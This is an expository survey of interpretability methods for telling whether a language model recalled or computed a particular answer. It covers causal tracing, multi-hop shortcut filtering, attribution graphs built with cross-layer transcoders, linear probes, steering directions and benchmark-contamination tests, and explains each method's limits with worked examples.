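Earlier work concluded that models recall facts in the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, but only the exact-recall group clearly supports this. When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork, the average still peaked in the middle layers. Anyone who saw only the average could have concluded that the model recalled all the facts this way, although two-thirds of the examples came from groups without that pattern. The researchers suggest that exact recall may dominate the average because the model is more confident in those predictions. Two Llama 2 models gave similar results.

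They also trained a small neural network to identify an example's group from its tracing results alone. It chose the right group out of four 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent by chance. This comes close to identifying the mechanism behind a single answer, but the groups also differ in other ways. All the people in the heuristics group are invented, while the subjects in the exact-recall group are well known, so the network may partly be detecting whether a name is familiar.

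PrISM also leaves out many of the hardest cases. If a model knows where Lindgren was born and her name also suggests Sweden, the example doesn't qualify for exact recall, because a heuristic is available. The researchers acknowledge that their filters detect only whether a model could have used a heuristic. They designed PrISM to collect clear examples of each group, not to classify every prediction.

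### Silent two-step questions

Questions that combine two facts raise the same problem. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which models had to complete without writing out intermediate steps. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" might have identified John Lennon first, or it might just associate her with the song.

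To remove such shortcuts, Biran and colleagues also gave each model the prompt without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). If the model answered either shortened prompt correctly, they discarded the question. This left more than 70,000 of their 82,020 questions for each of six models. They analyzed between 172 and 656 correct answers per model from these remaining questions.

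They then looked for the bridge entity (John Lennon in this example) by copying the activation at "Imagine" into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. The bridge entity appeared in 46 to 75 percent of the correct cases, depending on the model. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, it first appeared around layer 8 on average, while the final answer first appeared at the last token around layer 17. This is consistent with the model finding the performer first and then the spouse.

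However, the bridge entity appeared about as often when the models knew both facts but answered the combined question wrongly (41 to 78 percent of those cases). Its presence is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other work that similarly found that later layers often fail to use a bridge entity the model has correctly retrieved.

Biran and colleagues suspected that these models found the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact. They tested this with back-patching, in which they took an activation from a later layer and inserted it into an earlier layer on a second run of the same prompt. For 32 to 66 percent of the failed questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. These percentages assume the best pair is chosen for each question.

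*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers another explanation that fits the same experiment. In this explanation, the model recalls many related facts at once and extracts an answer from them, so it doesn't have to complete the two steps in order, one layer after another. Back-patching would help by making the relevant facts more likely to be recalled.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used a stricter filter. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, so the answer is the United States, but a model could guess that because her name often appears alongside the country's. Yang and colleagues therefore searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any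 of them. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the subject, and cases where it wrote out the intermediate step.

This left 7,232 questions for 41 models to answer. Each model's success rate counts only questions for which it knew both separate facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the strongest models in 2024, reached 82.6 and 84.5 percent when the bridge entity was a country, but only 6.7 and 5.7 percent when it was a year. Their overall rates were 8.4 and 7.6 percent, largely because most of the questions involved years.

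For comparison, Yang and colleagues built a set with nearly the same mix of question types but without the filters. Models' success rates on it averaged about three times as high as on the filtered set. If models combine facts equally often in both sets, about two-thirds of their successes on the unfiltered questions required a shortcut or a lucky guess. The remaining third could include answers for which a model had both a shortcut and a working two-step procedure.

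A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For a held-out group of people, the models could usually name the friend and give the friend's birthday when asked separately, but in most experiments they rarely answered the combined question correctly. So when a model gets such a question right, its knowledge of the separate facts is little evidence that it combined them.

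A correct answer that passes Yang and colleagues' filter probably came from combining two facts. But the model may not have used a shortcut to answer a question that fails the filter. For example, a model could still reach the answer through 1984 even though Scarlett Johansson and the United States appear together in many documents.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied the logit lens to correct answers from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, without filtering out questions with possible shortcuts. They scored how clearly the intermediate result appeared by taking the reciprocal of its best rank among the model's possible tokens at any layer, so a result that ranked first scored 1 and one that ranked second scored ½. For 82 percent of the examples, the intermediate result either reached the top two (a score of at least 0.5) or never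 reached the top ten (a score below 0.1).

How often the intermediate result appeared depended heavily on the kind of question. The antonym nearly always appeared first when the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, but the director almost never appeared when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. The intermediate result tended to be missing in tasks where a single fixed shift could move the model's representation of the question's subject close to its representation of the answer. Across tasks, this property explained 65 percent of the variation in the average score.

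A low score doesn't prove that the model skipped the intermediate step, since it could have represented the director in a form that the logit lens can't decode. Khandelwal and Pavlick report that a second decoding method and an intervention on the intermediate results supported their interpretation. Even so, we can't always infer how the model answered a particular question from the type of question. When the task was to add 100 to a number and double the result, scores varied widely among correct answers.

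## Mapping the computation behind a single prompt

Researchers running a patching experiment have to choose a component to patch and an altered prompt to compare with, so they can miss a mechanism they didn't think to look for. To build an attribution graph, they start from one prompt and one answer and trace contributions backward through the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one, and Lindsey and colleagues used the method on the Dallas question.

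### How to build an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which would make a map of neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one:

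features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> × residual stream at layer ℓ)

imitated MLP output at layer ℓ = sum of (*W*<sub>dec</sub> × features) over layers 1 to ℓ

*W*<sub>enc</sub> and *W*<sub>dec</sub> are learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training pushes the transcoder to match the real MLP outputs while activating as few features as possible. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it and checking which output words it promotes.

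Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose small errors build up from layer to layer. To correct these errors on a given prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns (how much each token position draws on each earlier one) and the numbers that LayerNorm divides by from the original run, and hold them fixed. They also add an error term at each layer to cancel the transcoder's error. The corrected model is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

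With attention and LayerNorm frozen, features affect each other linearly:

contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The contributions to a feature add up to its input. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas and 2 from features for capitals. Its input is 5, which is above its threshold of 4, so it is active. Removing either contribution would bring the input below 4 and switch the feature off completely. The graph records the size of each contribution in this run, which is different from the effect of removing it.

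The full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues add up each node's influence on the output along every path and keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 percent of the total influence, usually about a tenth of all nodes. This calculation ignores signs, so a feature that lowers the score of "Austin" can count as much as one that raises it. They then group features with related meanings by hand. The error terms stay in the graph as nodes with no inputs and no interpretation.

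The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change the activity of some features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. If feature A feeds directly into feature B, suppressing A is almost guaranteed to weaken B because the experiment freezes attention patterns, so a better test is whether the change also affects whatever B feeds.

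### From Dallas through Texas

In the graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features raise the score of "Austin", partly through features that promote that word specifically. The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to "Austin" that bypass the Texas features.

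When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. In the most telling experiment, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas run and activated the California features that had been active when the prompt mentioned Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

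If the model had only looked up the whole sentence, its answer would not have depended on a Texas step, and replacing that step would not have led it to the capital of California. The effect of the replacement is much better evidence than the presence of Texas among the activations. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity about as often when models got two-step questions wrong as when they got them right, whereas here the rest of the network clearly responded to the state that the researchers supplied.

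The result does not seem limited to one model. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of attribution graphs, cites work that found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Outside researchers can repeat such experiments on public models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool that computes the graphs and runs the interventions.

### How much credit goes to each route

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside "shortcut" reasoning. Their evidence establishes that the Texas features were active on this prompt and contributed to "Austin", but not that they contributed more than the direct route or that the model would have failed without them.

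*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats an attribution graph as a way to find out whether a model took a superficial route or one that resembles understanding. In its example, a medical question, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for the likely diagnosis, preeclampsia, before suggesting which other symptom to ask about. That reading may fit the medical case, but the Dallas graph contains both kinds of route, so it can't show that the model took one rather than the other.

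The Texas swap can't settle the question either. Researchers usually suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity, which does more than remove them. Suppose the direct route adds 4 points to "Austin", the Texas route adds 3, and "Sacramento" has 2. Setting the Texas route to zero would leave "Austin" ahead 4 to 2. Reversing it would subtract 3 points from the direct route's 4, leaving "Austin" with 1, and "Sacramento" would win even before anyone activated the California features. The swap could therefore succeed even in a network where the direct route alone was enough to produce "Austin".

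Ameisen and colleagues suppress the features so strongly because they suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. If so, setting the Texas features to zero would leave some of the Texas route active. This also means that nobody can remove exactly that route and see what remains. Suppressing the Dallas features doesn't help, because both routes start there.

One could instead add up the contributions in the graph, but that would give a split for the replacement model, and part of the total would come from error terms that belong to neither route. It also isn't clear what the direct route is. It might be a stored copy of the sentence, or a loose association between two cities in Texas that slightly raises "Austin" whenever Dallas comes up. The stored copy would be a memorizing circuit for this question, while the association would be closer to a heuristic, and the Dallas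 graph alone doesn't distinguish them.

### When each mechanism supplies part of the answer

Dividing credit between two mechanisms makes more sense when either could have produced the answer alone than when each supplies a different part of it. Lindsey and colleagues report that nearly every prompt they investigated involved several mechanisms working in parallel, and many of these did not compete with each other.

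For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used neither a table of whole sums nor the longhand method. In the graph, one path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get a last digit of 5. Other paths work from the approximate sizes of the numbers to a total somewhere near 92. The only number that fits both is 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. (The pattern isn't perfect. Suppressing the final 9 should by the same logic have given 92, but the model answered 91.)

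The step from 6 and 9 to 5 looks memorized, since it is a small lookup table. But it works for any pair of numbers with those endings, and it could not have produced 95 without the estimate of size. Whether the model remembered or calculated 95 therefore has no single answer, although the graph gives a fairly good account of what happened.

In 2024, Marks and colleagues used a sparse feature circuit to find the two mechanisms that lead Pythia 70M to continue the numbered list with "4". One, which they call general succession, promotes the next item, and the other, which they call induction, copies from earlier lists. A sparse feature circuit is similar to an attribution graph but is built with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into interpretable features. A transcoder instead imitates the computation that turns one activation into another.

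Copying alone would presumably repeat a number that had already appeared, so it is unlikely to be an independent route to "4". Mueller's reanalysis supports this. The induction features respond to particular contexts, such as sequences of numbers, and feed into the more general succession features. Removing the induction features would therefore weaken succession too, and an experimenter who compared the effects of removing each set of features would count part of the contribution twice.

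Mueller's circuit also contains features for commas in lists of numbers and for numbers inside citations. The citation features may be there only because the sample of texts had many citations. Marks and colleagues looked for features that mattered across a group of similar texts, so their circuit doesn't show that both mechanisms took part every time the model wrote "4". The Dallas and addition graphs are more useful here because each describes a single run.

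### Whether the replacement model works the same way

All of this depends on how closely the replacement model follows the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement model that used their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer language model, leaving out the corrections for individual prompts. It chose the same next token as the original about 50 percent of the time on deliberately difficult prompts, which the original answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Agreement can be far higher on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the paper's memory tasks.

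Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way and compared the changes inside them, which is a stronger test than checking that their outputs agree. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features influence each other, but they are less reliable for long chains of effects.

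A more specific worry bears directly on the Dallas case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this kind of transcoder tends to turn a computation with several steps into one with a single step. In a LessWrong post on the same work, the researchers describe setting the weights of a tiny network by hand so that it computed whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer compared the members of each pair, and the second combined the results. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network.

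The transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the statement true. Anyone who relied on the transcoder would have concluded that the network recognized memorized cases, when it actually computed the answer in two steps.

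The researchers blame the way training penalizes active features. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's outputs to all layers, joined into one vector. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.4, whereas two separate features writing one vector each would have lengths that add up to 2. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the later result directly than when a separate feature represents the step in between.

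Large models offer only indirect evidence, because nobody knows their true circuits. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in graphs from a cross-layer transcoder came from the first two layers, while with single-layer transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers. One reader of the post replied that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That standard is sensible for many purposes, but someone who wants to know how a model reached a particular answer cares about the intermediate step.

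So the direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" may be partly an artifact, because the model could have gone through Texas while the transcoder skipped that step. The same bias would not add a Texas step that the model didn't have, and the swap tested that step in the original model. The evidence that the model used the two-step route is much stronger than the evidence that it also used a shortcut.

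High completeness scores don't remove this worry. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training such transcoders, reports graph completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, meaning very little of the input to important nodes came from error terms. But the worry arose with the hand-built network even though its transcoder made no errors at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to train a transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly.

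### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples they think they have described only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Attention is one of the main gaps. With the attention patterns frozen, the graph shows what information moved between token positions, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that was active on the text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which anyone would need to know to tell recall from a guess. The intervention experiments usually hold attention fixed too, so they don't fill the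 gap.

Researchers have made some progress on simpler prompts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave a model additional training so that its attention heads made fewer connections, then traced how it completed "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five pairs of positions and heads late in the network carried 80 percent of the contribution that the features for "large" made to the answer, and the researchers could trace which other features had influenced those five. A similar analysis of the ordinary model gave a much more complicated circuit. The extra training may have changed how the model answers, so the simpler circuit may not be the one that produced the original model's answer.

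Graphs also normally show only active features. If a stored answer had suppressed a general procedure, as in the earlier example of preemption, the graph would omit the procedure. That is correct for assigning credit, because the procedure contributed nothing to the answer. But sometimes a model answers correctly because it suppressed something that would have prevented the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. It correctly names Michael Jordan's sport partly because these features are inactive. The researchers found this by comparing the prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", a name the model didn't recognize.

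## Reading the mechanism from activations with probes

An attribution graph takes a lot of work for each prompt. A probe takes much less, because researchers can train it once and then apply it to every answer a model gives. A probe that could reliably distinguish recall from computation would show directly which one produced "Austin".

### How researchers train and score a probe

To train a probe, researchers run the model on many prompts and save the activation at one layer and one token position each time. They give each activation a label, such as 1 for "recalled" and 0 for "computed". A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the activation:

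probability of label 1 = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. The dot product multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds the results. For an activation of (2, 1), weights of (1.5, −1) and a constant of −1, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 73 percent. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. A simpler way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other.

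Researchers should test a probe on examples they did not use to train it. Besides accuracy, they often report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a random example with label 1 a higher score than a random example with label 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The logit lens, which earlier revealed correct sums beneath memorized false ones, works like a set of probes that need no training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, write it as

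predictions at layer ℓ = softmax(LayerNorm(*x*<sub>ℓ</sub>) *W*<sub>U</sub>)

where *x*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the residual stream after layer ℓ and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the unembedding matrix. Each column of *W*<sub>U</sub> belongs to one token and acts as a ready-made probe for it. This makes the logit lens convenient for finding "Texas" in a middle layer, provided that the layer represents Texas in roughly the form the last layer would use. No token stands for "the model is recalling this", so the logit lens can't detect recall itself.

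### What a probe can detect

Probes that reveal an intermediate result, such as Texas in the Dallas question, offer only indirect evidence of how the model reached its answer. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on Knights and Knaves puzzles and their solutions, without any reasoning steps. Each character in these puzzles either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from what they say. The researchers then trained probes to tell whether a given statement about a puzzle was true. The probes were nearly perfect around the 14th or 15th layer, and for puzzles with more characters they became accurate only in later layers.

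This suggests that the model had learned to work out who was lying, but the researchers tested each probe on the same 400 statements they had trained it on. Each activation in this model contains 4,096 numbers, and a probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The comparison with the original model is stronger evidence, since the same kind of probe did much worse before fine-tuning. Even a perfect probe would show only that the model had the information, which it may not have used.

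Other probes predict whether an answer is correct. They don't help explain how a model reached a correct answer, because 95 is the right answer to 36 + 59 whether the model recalled it or calculated it. Correctness can also distort the results of probes meant to detect something else. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) considers probes for whether a benchmark question was in a model's training data. An activation taken after the answer partly reflects the probability the model assigned to that answer. Models do better on questions they were trained on, so the probe may be detecting the better performance rather than the training itself. Braun therefore takes activations before the answer begins.

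To identify the mechanism directly, a probe would have to detect the kind of process, such as recall or reasoning. Training examples are hard to find because someone has to know which process produced each answer.

### A direction for reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, avoided this difficulty by labelling questions instead of answers. They had GPT-4o score each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning), and split the questions into memory and reasoning groups at 0.5. They also counted two sets of grade-school mathematics problems as reasoning, and questions about facts and the humanities as memory. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they averaged the activations at the last token of each question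 within each group, then subtracted the memory average from the reasoning average.

The resulting direction separated the two groups well in both English and Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, questions' positions along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. Programming problems, which seem to need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the groups.

The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to their activations, pushing toward reasoning for reasoning questions and toward memory for memory questions. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and stayed the same in the other two. They separately tested 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from their labels. Moving the activations to the side that matched the label raised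 accuracy from 0 to 21 percent. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy started at zero only because the researchers had selected failures, and guessing among ten options would get about 10 percent right.

These experiments show that the direction can influence answers, but not that it distinguishes recall from reasoning, because the labels also follow the topic. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers, so a probe could match many of the labels by detecting numbers. It was also instructed to score inference from humanities knowledge as 0. One example in the instructions, a legal question about an injured neighbour, gets only 0.35 even though the accompanying analysis describes it as requiring multi-step reasoning.

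*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested how much such a direction adds to what the wording alone reveals. This small study used one model with 0.6 billion parameters, 200 mathematics problems, and 200 factual questions of similar length.

| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% |
| Words in the question | 96.0% |
| One direction in the activations | 99.75% |
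| Activations, with random labels | 48.8% |

A classifier without access to the model's activations separated the groups of questions almost as well as the direction did. The direction also reached an AUC of about 0.99 in the first of 28 layers, before the model could have done much toward answering. Nabi therefore presents the direction as a way to separate these groups and does not claim to have found a reasoning mechanism.

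The direction also changed after further training. In a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a new probe still separated the groups with 99.5 percent accuracy, but the old and new directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45. So researchers would need to recheck a probe after each round of training, even if it had once identified recall correctly.

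For a single answer, the interesting cases are mathematics problems whose activations fall on the memory side. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized some of these. They compared GSM8K, a widely published set of grade-school problems, with GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variations of each of 100 GSM8K problems. Pushing the models toward memory lowered accuracy much more on the variations than on GSM8K, where a slight push helped a little. This could be because the models had memorized some GSM8K answers, or because the variations were harder and easier to disrupt. The test compared whole datasets, so it doesn't show whether the individual problems on the memory side were the memorized ones. The models also wrote up to 200 tokens after the point where the researchers took the activation, so much of the computation behind an answer could have happened after that point.

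### Labels from failed variants

Xie and colleagues tried to label individual answers. They changed one statement in a puzzle, or part of one, so that the solution was different but the difficulty was similar. If a model solved the original but failed the variant, they labelled the original as memorized. If it solved both, they labelled it as reasoned. For a whole set of puzzles, this gives a memorization score:

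score = (number solved − number solved both before and after the change) ÷ total

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, the score is 0.3. On the eight-person puzzles used in fine-tuning, scores reached about 0.5. The models also got better at unseen puzzles as they memorized more of the training set, so they were probably using both memory and reasoning.

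The researchers then trained probes to predict the label of each three-person puzzle that their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had solved. The probe on the best layer had an AUC of 0.70 on held-out puzzles, compared with 0.627 for a classifier that used text features such as words and length. Activations from the model before fine-tuning were less informative, which suggests that the probe partly detected something the model had learned from the puzzles.

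An AUC of 0.70 means that the probe would rank a random "memorized" puzzle above a random "reasoned" one 70 percent of the time. That is much worse than the near-perfect separation of mathematics from trivia, but recognizing the topic doesn't help with these puzzles. Even if every label were right, this AUC would be too low to determine with confidence how the model solved a particular puzzle.

Many of the labels may be wrong. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves any puzzle of this kind 70 percent of the time, with independent errors. It will fail the variants of 30 percent of the puzzles it solved, and those puzzles will all be labeled as memorized. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured how small changes to the input affect eight code-writing models. They acknowledge that a large drop in performance may reflect either memorization or a gap in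 the model's knowledge.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model with both a stored solution and a working procedure could recall its answer to the original problem but compute its answer to the variant. The recalled answer would then be misclassified as reasoned.

The labels also depend heavily on which change the researchers make to the puzzles. When they swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, Llama 3 8B failed almost every puzzle, and its memorization score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model kept assuming knights are truthful. That assumption would cause failures no matter how the model had solved the original puzzles.

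Looking at which wrong answer the model gives would help. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why, using mathematics problems. After a small edit that changes a problem's meaning, a model that relies on memory should tend to give the old answer, while one that reasons should change its answer. Rewording the problem without changing its meaning should mainly hurt a model that relies on memory. So if a model answers the altered puzzle with the original solution, memory is a more likely explanation than if it makes some unrelated mistake. The averages in *The Riddle Riddle* give this approach some support. But the error occurred in a different run, and the label describes how reliable the model is on similar questions, so the label is only indirect evidence about the run that produced the correct answer.

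Yan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the same questions before and after reinforcement learning. This mathematics model from Alibaba improves on some benchmarks even when the training rewards it at random or for incorrect answers. Such rewards can hardly teach mathematics, so they suspected that the training made the model retrieve solutions it had memorized. If the model answered a question wrongly before the training and correctly afterward, they counted the question as leaked, meaning that the model had seen it earlier. They traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20, where they think the model commits to a stored answer.

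These labels concern the original questions, which is an advantage over using variants. But the model also improved slightly on a benchmark it was unlikely to have seen, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and to abilities it already had. The same causes could explain its improvement on some of the questions they labelled as leaked. For one leaked question, they used the logit lens to compare a run that gave the correct answer, "4", with a run that gave "3". Comparing runs on one question rules out differences in topic, but the contrast is between success and failure, and it could also arise if the model computed 4 in one run and made a mistake in the other.

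### Detecting recalled benchmark answers

Several 2026 studies look for signs that a model has memorized particular benchmark questions. Their methods could supply better labels for probes, and most don't require access to activations.

The most convincing method is to ask for an answer that the model could not work out. *Reveree* (2026) uses security challenges in which the solver analyzes a program to find a secret string called a flag. Claude Opus 4.7 was given only the descriptions of challenges from picoCTF, a public collection, and produced the exact flag for 7.4 percent of them. It had almost certainly stored those flags. For a further 18.5 percent, it matched at least four consecutive characters of the flag, which is weaker evidence because a model might guess part of a flag from the description. On another collection, no model produced a complete flag.

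Most benchmark answers don't have this property, so researchers ask models to reconstruct parts of the question instead. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes showing models only the answer choices of medical questions and having them write the question. The paper warns that a model might infer the question from distinctive choices, and that failing to reconstruct it doesn't prove the question was new to the model.

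Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid either a wrong answer choice or one word of the question and asked six models to fill it in. On average, this test flagged 72.5 percent of 513 questions as memorized. That figure is probably too high, because models supplied the exact missing word 47.4 percent of the time, and a fluent model can often guess a word from the rest of the sentence. They reproduced a hidden wrong choice exactly in only 14.2 percent of cases, but those matches are harder to explain without memorization.

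Written reasoning can hide the effects of memorization. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that had trained on GSM8K problems. When the model could write out its reasoning, it did equally well on those problems and on comparison problems, and the paper's method detected no contamination. The paper therefore recommends making the model answer immediately. This may reveal a memorized answer, but it doesn't show whether the model used that answer when it could write out its reasoning.

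Activation probes have done poorly at this task once researchers control for other differences between the questions. Braun reports that an earlier probe reached an AUC of 0.698 at separating documents from before a model's training cutoff from later ones, which also differ in topic and style. It reached only 0.540 and 0.519 at separating benchmark questions that a model had seen once or twice from unseen questions in the same benchmarks. In tests that controlled for such differences, Braun found no reliable sign of memorization, even in deliberately contaminated models. One result looked significant at first (*p* = 0.0075), but not after Braun accounted for uncertainty in the control (*p* = 0.0745). Braun also warns against using the scores to judge single questions.

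Even a perfect detector of memorized questions would not show whether memorization produced a particular answer. Braun cites work by Magar and Schwartz that distinguishes memorization, in which a model has stored a test item, from exploitation, in which the stored item changes its answer. They found that models can memorize items without exploiting them. So a model that can recite a flag may still have found it by analyzing the program.

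### Information that the model does not use

Similarly, an activation can carry information that the model doesn't use, so high probe accuracy shows only that the information is present. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Someone finding their way around Toronto uses only the information about the streets, but an expert could still identify the ink, just as a probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's answer. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation only if the system can use the information it carries and the state plays a causal role in the system's behaviour.

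Researchers use control tasks to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's own ability to learn. They train the same kind of probe on the same examples with random labels. If this second probe does almost as well, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence about what the activations contain. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity. This check would have been useful for the Knights and Knaves probe, which was scored on its training examples.

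Nabi's probe passed this kind of test, scoring close to chance with random labels, but a classifier using only the words reached 96 percent accuracy with the real labels. The test can't detect whether a probe has learned the topic, because random labels are unrelated to the topic. Braun therefore recommends comparing the probe with the best classifier that uses only surface features of the text, as a second control. A probe that beats both controls has probably found something in the activations beyond the wording, but the model may not use it.

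Erasure tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers remove the part of an activation that lies along the probed direction and let the model continue:

*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*)*r*

where *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1. If *h* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), and a probe along *r* can no longer tell this activation from any other. Hong and colleagues define this operation but report results only for steering. Steering shows that a model responds when researchers add something to its activations, which can happen even if that direction made no difference to the original answer.

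If erasing a direction changes the answer, something encoded along it mattered in that run, but it may not be the property the label describes. For example, if the direction also records whether a question contains numbers, erasing it could make the model get a sum wrong, however it normally does the sum. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the information, it may have had another copy elsewhere, or later layers may have compensated. Braun notes that methods of this kind can make a property undetectable to a linear probe while leaving the model's behaviour largely intact.

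Erasure is most useful for intermediate results, such as the bridge entities in *Reason to Rote*. It is less relevant for a probe that detects recall, because an activation could be a reliable sign of recall without helping to produce the answer. Erasing it would then not change the answer, even if the probe was right.

Training such a probe requires examples whose mechanism researchers have established in some other way, for instance by intervening on the model during the same run. Networks with memorized false answers could provide some of these examples. Researchers would then have to show that the probe still works when the memorized answer is true, which would again require knowing which mechanism produced the answer.

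## Testing whether the usual mechanism produced this answer

Researchers can start with many of a model's correct answers, find the mechanism that usually produces them, and then test whether it also ran on a new input. This approach doesn't require sorting examples by mechanism to train a probe. If the usual mechanism didn't run, the test would not show what ran instead.

### A usual reason and a rare one

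A small program reads three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and accepts them if max(*a*, *b*) = max(*b*, *c*). It accepts 7, 9 and 4 because *b* is the largest, which makes both maxima 9. It also accepts 9, 4 and 9, where both maxima are 9 because *a* and *c* are equal. If the numbers are random whole numbers from 1 to 100, the program accepts about 34.3 percent of triples. In 33.8 percent of all triples, *b* is at least as large as *a* and *c*, and in only 0.5 percent are *a* and *c* equal and larger than *b*. Someone who looked at a few dozen accepted triples would therefore probably miss the second reason.

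The program also accepts 5, 9 and 5. The usual reason applies, because both maxima come from *b*. But as in the earlier cases of preemption, the output would be the same without it, since the program would also have accepted if *b* had been 3. Whether the usual reason applied is therefore a separate question from whether the output depended on it.

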